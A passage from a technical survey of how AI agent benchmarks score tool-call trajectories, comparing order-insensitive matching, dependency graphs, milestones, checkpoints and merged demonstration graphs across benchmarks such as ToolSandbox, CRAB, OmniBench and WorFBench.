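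A sequence of groups can't express every partial order. When the agent must log in before changing the address, the task has 12 valid orderings. Putting the login first and then grouping N, P and A accepts only six of them. Listing N and P as calls that may happen at any time removes that restriction, but it also lets the agent add them after placing the order. Describing this task exactly requires separate constraints between steps, which a dependency graph provides.

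### How the choice of score changes the results

*GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies three of these scores to the same runs. Each of its 53 geographic analysis tasks ends with a map, and the reference solutions use 6.7 tool calls on average and 17 at most. The any-order score is the F1 between the set of tool names in the run and the set in the reference. The in-order score is the length of their longest common subsequence divided by the length of the reference.

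The third score has "exact match" in its name but gives partial credit. It is the number of calls that match the reference before the first difference, divided by the length of the reference. On the shopping task, P A N O scores 0/4 because it starts with a different call, while the invalid N O P A scores 1/4.

Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each final map with the reference map and rate it from 0 to 100. They ran seven models with four agent designs. The basic agent simply calls tools. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. A Plan-and-Solve agent writes a complete plan and follows it without adjustment, and a Plan-and-React agent also plans first but can react to errors within each step. These five results show how much the scores can diverge:

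| Model and design | Any order | In order | Matching start | Final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, basic | 68.3 | 51.6 | 29.7 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 69.0 | 51.5 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| Claude, ReAct | 83.6 | 69.7 | 55.0 | 78.1 |
| Claude, Plan-and-React | 84.9 | 73.0 | 45.5 | 79.0 |
| Gemini, Plan-and-Solve | 85.2 | 67.3 | 61.0 | 3.7 |

The paper's text identifies the last two models as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, although its tables label them Claude 3.5 and Gemini-1.5.

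GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are almost level on the first two scores but 16 points apart on the third. With Plan-and-React instead of ReAct, Claude's matching-start score was 9.5 points lower, while its map score was slightly higher. A single different call near the start can cause such a drop even if every later call is correct.

Matching tool names also doesn't show whether a call worked. With Plan-and-Solve, Gemini named mostly the right tools, often in the reference order, but its maps were almost worthless. The agent had no way to adjust its plan, and without one, an error in one step can ruin all the steps that depend on it.

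Yu and colleagues interpret the drop from the any-order score to the in-order score as evidence that models struggle to keep long workflows intact, but order is only one possible cause. The any-order score counts each tool once, while the in-order score counts every use. If the reference uses one tool three times and the agent uses it once, the any-order score is 1 and the in-order score is 1/3, with no ordering error. Some of the drop may also come from valid reorderings, which the in-order score penalises.

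### Pairing calls whose arguments match only partly

Multiset match treats two calls as either the same or different. Arguments are often close without being identical, for example when an agent searches for "lined notebook A5" instead of "A5 notebook, lined". To give credit for near matches, an evaluator must decide which of the agent's calls to compare with which reference call. Each call should count only once, or a single good call could earn credit for several requirements.

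Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *M³-Bench*, a benchmark of tasks that combine images with tool use, do this in four steps:

1. They write each call as text, including its tool and arguments, and use a language model to turn the text into a vector. The similarity of two calls is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
2. They group calls by tool, so that a search can never match a purchase.
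3. Within each group, a pair with similarity of at least 0.6 has a cost of 1 minus its similarity. Pairs below 0.6 receive a fixed penalty cost instead.
4. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost, without trying every possibility. The evaluator then discards any assigned pairs below 0.6.

Suppose the customer wants a lined notebook and a blank one, and the agent describes both products somewhat differently from the reference. The similarities might look like this:

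| Reference call | Agent's first call | Agent's second call |
|---|---|---|
| Add lined notebook | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Add blank notebook | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Pairing the calls in order gives a total of 0.10 plus the penalty, because 0.40 is below the threshold. Pairing them the other way gives 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. With a penalty of 1, the second total is lower, so the algorithm uses that assignment and matches both reference calls, for a recall of 2/2.

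A greedy method pairs calls one at a time and doesn't revise its choices. It would pair the agent's first call with the lined notebook, because their similarity of 0.90 is the highest available. The only call left for the blank notebook would have a similarity of 0.40, which is too low to count as a match, so recall would be 1/2.

*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses greedy matching in a training reward. It goes through the reference calls in order and pairs each with the best unused call to the same tool. A pair gets 0.4 for the tool name, 0.3 more if the argument names match and 0.3 more if their values match too. The reward averages these scores over the reference calls and doesn't penalise extra calls.

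When all the agent's calls are correct, greedy matching finds every pair regardless of order, but order can matter when some calls are wrong. Suppose the agent adds pencils instead of the notebook but adds the pens correctly. Both calls score 0.7 against the notebook, and suppose the method breaks this tie in favour of the earlier call. If the agent adds the pencils first, greedy matching pairs them with the notebook for 0.7 and the pens with the pens for 1, an average of 0.85. If the agent adds the pens first, greedy matching pairs them with the notebook, which leaves the pencils to be paired with the pens, and the average drops to 0.7. Optimal assignment, which *ToolRL* also uses, gives 0.85 in either order.

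The similarity threshold can also cause errors. Zhou and colleagues chose 0.6, and a stricter 0.8 for measuring the quality of arguments, by asking 30 people who work with such tools to judge 40 pairs of calls. Such thresholds suit search terms better than details that must be exact. Two delivery addresses that differ only in the house number may be very similar as text, so a wrong address could count as a match.

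Their results also show why precision can mislead. The reference solutions average about six calls per task. GPT-5 made almost 15, with a recall of 0.63 and a precision of 0.26, while Claude 4.5 Haiku made fewer than three, with a recall of 0.19 and a precision of 0.48. A panel of language models rated GPT-5 much higher on task completion, at 0.67 against 0.41. The extra calls added time and expense, but they didn't stop GPT-5 from completing more of the work.

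Since the assignment ignores order, Zhou and colleagues measure order separately. Their reference trajectories group calls that can run in parallel into one step. They take every pair of matched calls that fall in different steps in both trajectories, and the score is the share of these pairs that the agent made in the reference order.

If the reference puts N, P and A in one step and O in the next, the trajectory P A N O reverses none of the three relevant pairs and scores 1, while N O P A reverses two and scores 1/3. If the reference lists all four calls as separate steps, each trajectory reverses two of six pairs and scores 2/3. Whether the score separates the two trajectories therefore depends on how the reference groups the calls, as in Apple's framework. The login example causes the same difficulty for both methods.

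### Combining call coverage with the final state

Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, train agents with a reward that ignores the order of calls but also checks the result. The reward is the product of two terms, each either 0 or 1:

- The state term is 1 if the environment's final state equals the state after the reference trajectory.
- The coverage term is 1 if, for every reference call, there is some call by the agent that matches it. A match needs the same tool and the same value for every argument in the reference call, but the agent may add optional arguments.

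In one of their examples, an agent must move a report into an archive folder and delete a temporary file. The agent earns the full reward even if it does these in reverse order. If it does both but then creates the temporary file again, coverage is 1 but the final state is wrong, so the reward is 0. An agent that only moves the report fails on both coverage and final state.

On the shopping task, P A N O passes both terms, but N O P A passes only the coverage term. The final state therefore distinguishes the two sequences without any information about which steps depend on which.

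The word "some" in the coverage term allows one call to match several reference calls. If the reference adds two identical notebooks and the agent adds one, that call matches both, and coverage is still 1. The state term catches the mistake because the final order contains only one notebook.

The state term can't detect that an agent skipped a repeated call if the call only reads information. Suppose a task requires checking an account balance before and after a transfer. An agent that makes the transfer but checks the balance only once ends in the same state, and its one check matches both required checks, so it receives the full reward.

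One call can satisfy even two different requirements, because extra arguments don't prevent a match. If the reference uses both `ls`, which lists the visible files, and `ls` with an extra option that also lists the hidden ones, the second call satisfies both requirements. Requiring one-to-one matches would fix these cases, but an agent that looks up a policy only after acting on it would still receive the full reward.

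The coverage term also produces false negatives. The agent in the archive example could copy the report into the folder and delete the original instead of moving it. The files end up in the same places, but no call matches the required move, so the reward is 0. The state term alone would accept this solution, but it would not detect skipped lookups.

Zhong and colleagues use the reward to test a remedy for a different problem, which is that in GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward, and a model trained only on good demonstrations tends to repeat itself. They first train the model on equal numbers of successful and failed trajectories, each labelled with a marker for high or low reward. During GRPO, each of the five attempts in a group receives one of the two markers at random, which makes a mixture of successes and failures more likely. At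 test time the model always receives the high-reward marker.

The method was tested on 80 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, after training on 720 others. The tasks involve simulated services such as a file system and a ticket desk.

| Training before GRPO | Markers during GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task training or GRPO | – | 11.25% | 0% |
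| Successful trajectories only | No | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Successful trajectories only | Yes | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Labelled successes and failures | No | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Labelled successes and failures | Yes | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Claude Opus 4.5, the best closed model in the comparison, reached 61.25%, but it was not trained on this benchmark's tasks. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the labelled successes and failures. Adding markers during GRPO then raised Qwen's score by 11.25 points and Llama's by 2.5 points, or only two of the 80 tasks.

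These comparisons don't isolate the coverage term, because every GRPO run used the same reward. Measuring the term's effect would require an otherwise identical training run with the state term alone, and a test that also checks whether the agent made the necessary lookups.

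## Checking a trajectory against a dependency graph

A dependency graph shows which steps depend on which, information that a single reference trajectory lacks. It is a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are steps or subgoals and whose edges show which must come first. For the shopping task, the graph has four nodes and three edges, which lead from N, P and A to O.

The most direct score is the share of edges that a trajectory satisfies, where an edge counts only if both steps occur and are in the right order. P A N O satisfies all 3 edges. N O P A satisfies 1 of 3, because only N comes before O, so this score separates the two trajectories.

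The fraction of edges respected is a poor measure of progress, though. An agent that fills the cart and sets the address but never places the order scores 0/3, because every edge ends at O. The trajectory N O P A scores higher, although it sends the customer the wrong order. Counting an edge as respected unless its steps occur in the wrong order would be worse, because an agent that does nothing would score 3/3. The alternative is to give credit for nodes and use the edges to determine when a node counts.

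### Matching milestones to turns

Apple's ToolSandbox was an early benchmark of this kind. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, test language models as assistants on a simulated phone, while another model plays the user. The evaluator looks for milestones, which are checkable intermediate events or conditions. In one scenario the user wants to send a text message, but cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

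1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts with the correct arguments.
3. The agent has called the message tool with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The agent may turn on the service before or after it looks up the contact, so the graph has two linear extensions.

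At each turn, meaning each message between the user, the agent and the tools, the evaluator saves a snapshot of the databases and the tool calls so far. It then scores how similar each milestone is to each turn, from 0 to 1. For a database entry, this score is the geometric mean of the similarities of its fields. The phone number must match exactly, while the text gets a ROUGE-L score, based on the longest common subsequence of words. If the number is right and the text scores 0.81, the entry scores √(1 × 0.81) = 0.9. A wrong number makes the entry score 0, whatever the text scores.

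Finally, the evaluator assigns the m milestones to turns. It considers only assignments f that put the milestones in an order the graph allows, and keeps the one with the highest average similarity:

score = max over valid f of (1/m) × Σ sim(vᵢ, f(vᵢ))

Suppose the agent finds the contact, tries to send the message, gets an error, turns on the service and sends the message again. Even if the failed call resembles milestone 3, it comes before milestone 1, so the best assignment uses the second call. With the text from the example above, the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.975. The failed attempt doesn't lower the score, because Lu and colleagues measure efficiency separately by counting turns.

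In the shopping task, if each step is a milestone that matches only the turn in which it happens, P A N O scores 1 and N O P A scores 3/4. In the second case, the evaluator can credit N, P and A, but no O comes after them. Crediting O where it happened would leave P and A without a match and give only 2/4.

The benchmark has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools. GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, averaged 73.0 out of 100, compared with 69.2 for Claude 3 Opus and 31.4 for the best open model. These figures are average similarities, not shares of completed tasks, so a run that reaches three of four milestones contributes 75 to the average.

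Some larger models did worse than smaller ones when one tool depended on a state that another tool had to change first. GPT-4 scored 69.2 in these scenarios, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6. GPT-4 tended to make dependent calls in parallel, as if their order didn't matter, and the environment is designed to make such calls fail.

### Minefields and the cost of writing milestones

A minefield is an event that must not happen. The evaluator matches minefields the same way as milestones, and if their score is not zero, the whole trajectory scores 0.

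Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly in scenarios where the agent lacks a tool it needs. In one, the agent has to calculate the time until a date but can't get the current time. Calling the tool that subtracts two times is a minefield, because the agent would have to invent the current time. GPT-4 made this call and scored 0.

GPT-4o averaged 42.0 in this category, while Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models overall, scored 76.8. Lu and colleagues call the weak models' high scores a side effect, because a model that rarely makes a proper tool call also rarely triggers a minefield.

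In the shopping task, an order sent to the old address could be a minefield, which would reduce the score of N O P A from 3/4 to 0. Minefields are less suited to forbidding a particular sequence of two harmless events. The score of a minefield graph is also an average, so a graph with O followed by A would have a non-zero score as soon as the agent placed any order, and even P A N O would score 0.

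Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing milestones, especially mandatory intermediate ones, takes deep knowledge of the tools and many iterations. One expert wrote the scenarios, another tried to complete them acting as the agent, and at least four rounds of tests with models followed. They suggest that automatic drafting could make the method easier to scale.

Making a milestone mandatory means assuming that every correct solution passes through it, which can be false. If the agent takes the phone number from an earlier message instead of searching the contacts, its score can't exceed 3/4, even though the right message reaches the right person.

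### Checkpoints that become active

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CRAB*, a benchmark first released in 2024, use the graph while the agent is working instead of searching for the best match afterwards. Their agents operate an Ubuntu desktop, an Android phone or both. Each node is a checkpoint with a yes-or-no test of the current state, and the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. At the start, every checkpoint with no incoming edge is active.
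2. After each action, the evaluator tests all active checkpoints and marks those that pass as complete.
3. A checkpoint becomes active when all its prerequisites are complete, and the evaluator tests it immediately.
4. The evaluator repeats this until no further checkpoint becomes active, then waits for the next action.

The active checkpoints form the frontier of the partial order. In the shopping task, the trajectory P A N O completes P, then A, then N, which activates O just before the agent places the order. The completion ratio is the number of complete checkpoints divided by the total, so P A N O scores 4/4. In N O P A, O isn't active when the agent places the order, so the ratio is 3/4 unless the agent places another order later.

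The edges can also prevent unearned credit. For example, one task asks the agent to edit a file in the text editor Vim. One group of its checkpoints tests in turn whether a terminal is in front, Vim is open, Vim is closed, and the file has the right content. Vim is closed before the agent starts, so without an edge from "open" to "closed", an agent that did nothing would pass the "closed" test.

This example also shows that the evaluator has to remember completed checkpoints, since Vim can't be open and closed at once. But an agent then keeps credit for work it later undoes. If it removes the notebook from the cart after adding it, N stays complete, and only checking the contents of the final order can reveal the mistake.

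The 2025 version has 120 tasks with an average of 4.2 checkpoints each. GPT-4o working as a single agent completed 14.17% of tasks and 38.01% of checkpoints, compared with 75.00% and 85.10% for humans. Splitting the work between a planning agent and an acting agent raised task completion to 15.00%, a difference of one task, but lowered checkpoint completion to 34.00%.

*KGCE* (Liu, Liu and Zhao, 2026) uses the same completion ratio for 104 educational tasks on Windows and Android. It adds a backtracking ratio, the share of the agent's operations that go back because of an error, so an agent can recover from a mistake without losing credit for completion.

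### Depth weights and logical consistency

*What Limits Virtual Agent Application?* (Bu, Wu et al., 2025) presents OmniBench, whose evaluator activates subtasks in the same way but weights them by depth. A subtask's depth is its level in the graph, and its weight is its depth divided by the sum of all subtasks' depths. The coverage rate is the total weight of the completed subtasks.

If the first level has depth 1, then N, P and A each weigh 1/5 and O weighs 2/5. An agent that does everything except place the order scores 3/5 instead of 3/4. With four subtasks in a line, the first is worth 1/10 and the last 4/10. Bu and colleagues justify this weighting by arguing that deeper subtasks have more prerequisites. But the weights also depend on how finely the task author divides the work, since splitting an early subtask in two pushes everything after it one level deeper.

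The second measure, logical consistency, is meant to show how closely an agent's way of working resembles a human's. It is based on the observation that people prefer to finish everything they can in one application before switching to another, and it doesn't compare the agent with a recorded human order. The evaluator counts the pairs of consecutive subtasks that belong to the same application and divides by the highest count that any valid order achieves.

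When a task uses only one application, every valid order scores 1. The measure can penalise valid orders when there are several. Suppose the customer's address is in a separate profile app, while N, P and O take place in the shop:

| Trajectory | Valid | Neighbouring pairs in the same app | Logical consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A N P O or A P N O | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| The other four valid orders | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
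| N O P A, counting all its steps | No | 2 | 1 |
| N O P A, counting only completed subtasks | No | 1 | 1/2 |

Even the demonstrator's order, N P A O, scores only 1/2, and the invalid N O P A scores at least as high as four of the six valid orders. Logical consistency may usefully measure how often an agent switches applications unnecessarily, but using it in a correctness score or training reward would bring back the false negatives that the graph was supposed to remove.

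The measure also falls when an agent leaves work unfinished. An agent that sets the address, adds both items and then stops has one matching pair and scores 1/2, although it chose the best possible order. So a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent orders its work illogically. GPT-4o scored 49.0% for logical consistency, but its coverage rate was only 38.7%. Humans scored 92.8% for consistency and 80.1% for coverage.

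OmniBench contains 36,076 tasks that a program assembled from 255 subtasks in 49 applications. When the numbers of nodes and edges were the same, agents did much worse on tasks with branching graphs than on tasks whose subtasks formed a single line. GPT-4o scored 20.5% on the branching tasks.

Bu and colleagues also wrote three instructions for each of ten tasks, mentioning the subtasks in different orders but keeping the same graph. The standard deviation of the scores was 12.9 points for Aguvis, an agent fine-tuned to navigate interfaces, compared with 2.58 for the model it was built on. Adding OmniBench's graph-structured tasks to the training data reduced Aguvis's standard deviation to 2.67.

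### Comparing plans written as graphs

*Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares plans instead of trajectories. In its benchmark, WorFBench, a model receives a task and a list of possible actions, writes the necessary subtasks in one valid order and then adds the edges between them. The evaluator pairs these subtasks with those in a reference graph by similarity of wording, using an optimal one-to-one assignment and a threshold of 0.6, much as *M³-Bench* does for tool calls.

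The chain score is based on the order in which the model wrote the subtasks. The evaluator lists up to 20 linear extensions of the reference graph and finds the longest common subsequence between the model's order and each one. It then computes an F1 score from the length of the longest of these subsequences. P A N O is a linear extension, so it scores 1. The best match for N O P A is N P A, which gives 3/4. With a single reference order, in-order matching gave both trajectories 3/4.

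The limit of 20 orders can cause false negatives. A task with five subgoals that can be done in any order, followed by a final step, has 120 valid orders, and a correct plan that isn't among the 20 listed can score at most 5/6. This matters little in WorFBench, because 96% of the test graphs have no more than 20 orders.

An evaluator could also avoid the limit by directly finding the largest set of matched subtasks in which no pair is in a forbidden order. For a partial order, a standard matching algorithm finds this set in polynomial time, without listing any orders.

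The graph score measures how well the edges of the model's graph match those of the reference graph. The evaluator finds the largest set of matched subtasks among which both graphs have exactly the same edges. These subtasks and their edges form the maximum common induced subgraph, and the evaluator again computes an F1 from its number of nodes.

Suppose the model connects the shopping steps in a line, N → P → A → O. The chain score is 1 because the sequence is valid. But the two graphs agree on at most two nodes, such as A and O, so the graph score is 2/4, even though carrying out this plan would give the customer the right order.

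Two graphs that allow the same orders can get different graph scores. If the agent has to log in before changing the address, the reference has edges from the login to A and from A to O. These already imply that the login precedes O, but if a model also draws an edge from the login to O, its graph score falls from 1 to 4/5. Adding all implied edges to both graphs before comparing them would solve this. Graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one graph into another and can also serve as a training reward, has the same problem without this step.

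Qiao and colleagues describe a similar case in which OpenAI's o1 had to analyse a log file, look up a network policy and retrieve marketing figures. The three subtasks are independent, but o1 put the log analysis before the other two, which counts as an error. The plan would still work, but more slowly. They calculate that running independent subtasks in parallel would reduce average completion time by a fifth to a third. The graph score is therefore a reasonable measure of whether a model recognises which subtasks can run in parallel, but a low score doesn't mean the plan would fail.

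The benchmark has 18,679 training examples and 2,146 test examples, with an average of 4.17 subtasks per example. GPT-4 averaged 67.32 on the chain score and 52.47 on the graph score, and every other model also did worse on the graph score. Qiao and colleagues conclude that planning a graph is harder than planning a sequence. Part of the gap may arise because the graph score is stricter, since a plan can score 1 on the chain and 1/2 on the graph.

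The reference graphs may also contain errors, because GPT-4 drew their edges. An automatic filter rejected graphs whose edges contradicted the order of the reference solution. But it would accept a graph with too many edges, such as the line N → P → A → O, or one with no edges between the steps. The five volunteers who checked the test examples had to catch such errors.

### What a milestone reached too early should earn

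All these methods give full marks to P A N O, but they differ in how much credit they give to flawed trajectories. In this table each step is an event that the evaluator can match only when it happens:

| Trajectory | Edges respected | Lu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Bu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P A N O | 3/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N O P A (order placed too early) | 1/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
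| N P O (address forgotten) | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 2/5 |
| N P A (no order placed) | 0/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/5 |

The methods differ most on N P O. ToolSandbox's matching rule gives the forgotten address a similarity of 0 but still credits O, because a missing step can't be out of order. Under the activation rule, O never becomes active, so the agent loses credit for both the address and O.

The better treatment depends on why the edge exists. If it exists because the later step normally can't succeed without the earlier one, an agent that reaches the later milestone anyway has probably found another route. Suppose the phone could also send the text message over Wi-Fi, so the agent never turns on cellular service. The matching rule would give it 3/4, whereas the activation rule would give it 1/4, for the contact search alone. The activation rule would therefore penalize the agent much more for skipping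 a step it didn't need.

An edge may also express a rule, such as asking for consent before issuing a refund. Crediting the later step without the earlier one would then reward a violation, and withholding credit may not be enough. In N O P A, the agent sends the wrong order to the old address, while in N P A the customer can easily correct anything the agent has done. Each of the three benchmark methods gives both trajectories the same score, but a minefield can distinguish them.

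Conditions that stay true once met can also hide ordering mistakes. Suppose the agent issues the refund and only then asks for consent. Under the activation rule, the refund checkpoint becomes active only after the agent asks for consent. The evaluator then finds the refund in the database and marks the checkpoint as complete, so the agent scores 2/2 despite acting in the wrong order. The matching rule has the same weakness if the milestone is that the refund is in the database, because later snapshots still contain it. If the milestone is the call that issues the refund, the agent scores 1/2.

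The shopping task has this problem too. If the test for O only checks that an order exists, the trajectory N O P A still passes that test after P and A, so it scores 4/4. The test has to check that the order contains both items and has the new address.

That solution doesn't work for consent, since the refund looks the same whether the customer agreed before or after it. An evaluator can instead record when each condition first became true and compare these times with the graph's edges. ToolSandbox can also check that a particular database stayed unchanged between two milestones, which could detect a refund issued before the customer agreed. A similar check could confirm that no outside step comes between the steps of a block.

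### Tool calls and states as milestones

Even when the graph is correct, the score can depend on whether a milestone names a tool call or a state. In the text-message scenario, the message in the database already shows that the agent sent it, so the milestone for calling the message tool only gives partial credit for trying. If the phone had a second tool for sending messages, an agent that used it instead would lose a quarter of the score.

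In most cases, Lu and colleagues avoid this by checking changes in the databases instead of the calls that cause them. Their count of milestones by tool includes 17 tools, all of which only look things up or calculate. Naming the call is reasonable for lookups because they leave the databases unchanged.

It is less clear whether agents must use a tool for calculations. The designers meant to let agents do simple conversions themselves, but 56 milestones name the unit-conversion tool. An agent that did the arithmetic correctly without the tool would get no credit for those milestones.

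A milestone can also require that the agent used what it looked up. ToolSandbox can insert the output of one call into the condition for a later milestone, for example to check that the message went to the number the contact search returned. A match is stronger evidence than the order of the two calls, since an agent can look up a number and then message a different one.

Checkpoints for graphical tasks can require the expected route and so reject other valid ones. In one CRAB task, the agent must open a task list on the phone, have the desktop's settings program in front and switch the desktop to dark mode. The last checkpoint becomes active only after the second, so an agent that switched to dark mode with a terminal command would complete only the first of the three checkpoints. Removing the second would allow both routes. In the Vim task, by contrast, the instruction specifies Vim, so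 checking for the program is legitimate.

For some OmniBench subtasks, the evaluator also checks individual clicks. In one example from Bu and colleagues, the agent has to import tasks from a spreadsheet file. The evaluator checks that the agent clicked "More actions", that the import option appeared, and that the agent typed the file's path and clicked "Open". An agent that pressed Enter instead of clicking "Open" would fail. The evaluator never checks whether the tasks were imported, so an agent would pass even if the import failed after the click. The graph allows independent subtasks in any order, but within this subtask the evaluator still compares the agent's actions with a single expected route.

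## Several reference trajectories and graphs merged from them

Writing a dependency graph requires knowledge of the task that an evaluator may not have. Recording more correct trajectories requires less knowledge, because each trajectory shows a valid order and nobody has to explain why that order is valid.

### Taking the best match

The simplest way to use several references is to compare the agent's trajectory with each one and keep the highest score. If the evaluator adds P A N O as a second reference alongside N P A O, both orders score 4/4, but N O P A still scores 1/4 under position-by-position matching.

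Each recording allows full credit only for the order it shows. With K different recorded orders of n free subgoals, an agent that picks a valid order at random matches one of them exactly with probability K/n!. Three recordings cover half the valid orders of the shopping task, but ten recordings cover only 8% of the orders of five free subgoals. Under partial credit, extra references can raise the scores of invalid trajectories. For example, adding the reference N A P O raises the score of N O P A from 1/4 to 2/4.

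Im and colleagues record one default trajectory and list the valid actions on each of its screens, instead of recording whole alternative trajectories. For the shopping task, these would be N, P and A on the first screen, P and A on the second, A on the third, and O on the fourth. A task with five subgoals that can be done in any order, followed by a final step, would need 16 listed actions. Two language models proposed candidate actions, annotators corrected the lists, and three people voted on each step.

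Since the next screen is always the default one, the evaluator rewrites the agent's history as if the agent had taken the default action. An agent that starts with the pens then sees a cart containing a notebook. The resulting verdicts agreed with human evaluators 94.72% of the time. But the evaluator never tests the agent in the states its own choices lead to. If the agent fails to add the notebook whenever it starts with the pens, the evaluator won't detect the error.

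### Merging recordings into a state graph

To let the agent continue from its own states, an evaluator can merge the recordings into a graph:

1. Map each observation to an abstract state, a label that keeps what matters to the task and drops the rest.
2. Unite all observations that have the same label into one node.
3. Draw each recorded action as an edge from the state in which the demonstrator took it to the state that followed.
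4. Accept any path from the start to a final state, including paths that no demonstrator took.

Suppose the customer also wants a gift note (G), which the agent can add at any time before placing the order. One demonstrator does N P G A O and another does P N A G O. Both pass through the state where the cart holds the notebook and pens and nothing else is done. An agent can follow one demonstrator to that state and the other from there, so the graph also accepts N P A G O and P N G A O, for a total of four valid orders.

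The original shopping task is too short for merging to produce new trajectories. Merging two trajectories creates a new one only if they both reach and leave a shared state by different routes, which takes at least two free subgoals before that state and two after it. With three free subgoals and labels that record exactly which ones are done, the merged graph accepts only the recorded orders.

A merged graph can also describe tasks that a single partial order can't. In the example with two separate orders from one cart, the sequences N H P F and P F N H share only their start and end states, so their merged graph accepts exactly those two sequences. If one demonstrator adds the notebook from a wish list and another adds it from the product page, the two actions become parallel edges between the same two states.

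*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses merged graphs to predict agents' failures and next steps. It proves that its merging rule keeps every recorded trajectory acceptable, because merging only adds edges, but the added edges can create false positives. The method labels each state only by the last action, which may be good enough for prediction but is too coarse for scoring. With the recordings N P A O and P A N O, it would merge the two states that follow N, although the second already includes the pens and the address. The graph would then accept N O, which orders only the notebook and sends it to the old address.

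A prefix tree is stricter. It merges only the shared beginnings of trajectories, so it accepts no order that is absent from the references. *AgentLens* (2026) starts from such a tree to evaluate coding agents, but also merges later states that represent equivalent actions. It uses at least two successful runs of the same task and always leaves out the run it is scoring, which would otherwise match itself.

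### How many demonstrations a merged graph needs

The counts below are calculated from the definitions, not taken from a published result. They assume that the agent can complete n subgoals in any order before a final step and finishes each subgoal before starting another, and that the labels record exactly which subgoals are done. They also assume that the demonstrators' orders are chosen to overlap as little as possible.

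A task with n free subgoals has C(n, k) progress states in which exactly k of them are done, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For each k, a demonstration passes through only one of these states. Covering every progress state therefore takes at least C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) demonstrations, since that is the largest of these counts, and a well-chosen set of that many is enough.

Covering every valid action in every state takes more demonstrations. There are C(n, k) states with k of the n subgoals done, and any of the n − k remaining subgoals could come next, which gives C(n, k) × (n − k) state-action pairs. Each demonstration shows only one of these pairs for each k, so the number of demonstrations must be at least the largest value of this product over all k. A well-chosen set achieves this minimum.

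| Free subgoals | Valid orders | Demonstrations to cover every state | Demonstrations to cover every state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 120 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 252 | 1,260 |

The smaller number is enough if the evaluator accepts any move from one recorded state to another. The merged graphs described above accept only recorded actions, so they need the larger number to accept every valid order.

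Full coverage takes many more recordings when demonstrators choose their orders at random. With five subgoals that can be completed in any order, it takes about 120 demonstrations on average to see all 30 state-action pairs that are possible once two subgoals are done. If every demonstrator uses the same order, extra recordings add no new pairs.

### Graphs built from phone recordings

Most phone apps don't let an evaluator inspect their data, so several benchmarks simulate them with graphs of recorded screens. *Mobile-Bench-v2* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent search a graph of pages collected by random exploration and gives it step rewards at key pages. It also tests agents against a single path.

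*MobiFlow* (2026) merges complete recordings from real phones into graphs and covers 240 tasks in 20 apps. People or a model label the screens by how their interface elements are arranged, and unlabelled screens get a hash, a short code computed from the observation. Screens with the same label share all their recorded actions. Seven recordings reportedly cover all valid paths for posting a comment on the social network Weibo, which takes about 15 steps. Building that graph takes less than ten minutes, including manual checks.

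When an agent takes an action that isn't in the graph, *MobiFlow* may leave the screen unchanged, which can hide a serious mistake. Suppose an agent does N O P A O in a simulated shop built this way. The first attempt to place the order has no effect, and the second succeeds with both items and the right address. In a real shop, the first attempt would have sent the notebook to the old address.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, built one graph for 175 tasks, each with at least two correct paths and some typical wrong ones. They collected 7,643 screenshots, and the final graph contains 1,989, including 50 that they added by hand. A model that can read images describes each screenshot, and a program selects pairs with similar descriptions. The same model then checks whether getting from one screen in a pair to the other would take an action. If so, they stay separate. Tapping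 "Add to Cart" therefore creates a new state even if the page looks almost the same. People checked the result, corrected wrongly grouped screens and added missing actions.

*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs for 119 of its 249 tasks, which come from interviews with older adults. It matches screens by page signature, characteristic text, app, and interface components, and merges several human demonstrations of each task into a graph. An agent's action counts only if it matches an edge from the current state, with a tolerance of 50 pixels for taps and approximate matching for typed text. To succeed, the agent must reach a final state and declare that it has finished.

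None of these three benchmarks shows how closely its graph verdicts agree with live ones. *MobiFlow* reports closer alignment with human assessments than AndroidWorld, but gives no figure. Song and colleagues list ten tasks that agents failed both on a real phone and in the graph, sometimes for different reasons. Because the list covers only shared failures, it doesn't show how often the graph rejects a run that would succeed on a phone.

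In *ElderBench*, Gemini 3 Flash completed 70.00% of the live tasks but only 27.73% of the graph tasks. Zhan and colleagues suggest that requiring every action to match an edge may explain part of this gap, but the two groups also contain different tasks and apps. They measured the 93.08% agreement between human and automatic verdicts only on the live tasks. Im and colleagues still provide the best measurement of the effect of allowing alternative paths. Accepting the actions they listed roughly doubled the measured success rate on AndroidWorld tasks.

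### Labelling the steps of a live run

A graph can also serve as a map for describing a run in the real app. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs this way in GraceBench, which has 169 tasks in ten apps. An exploring agent built the graphs instead of demonstrators, and people reviewed them before choosing the tasks. The process reduced 3,265 observations to 2,909 states.

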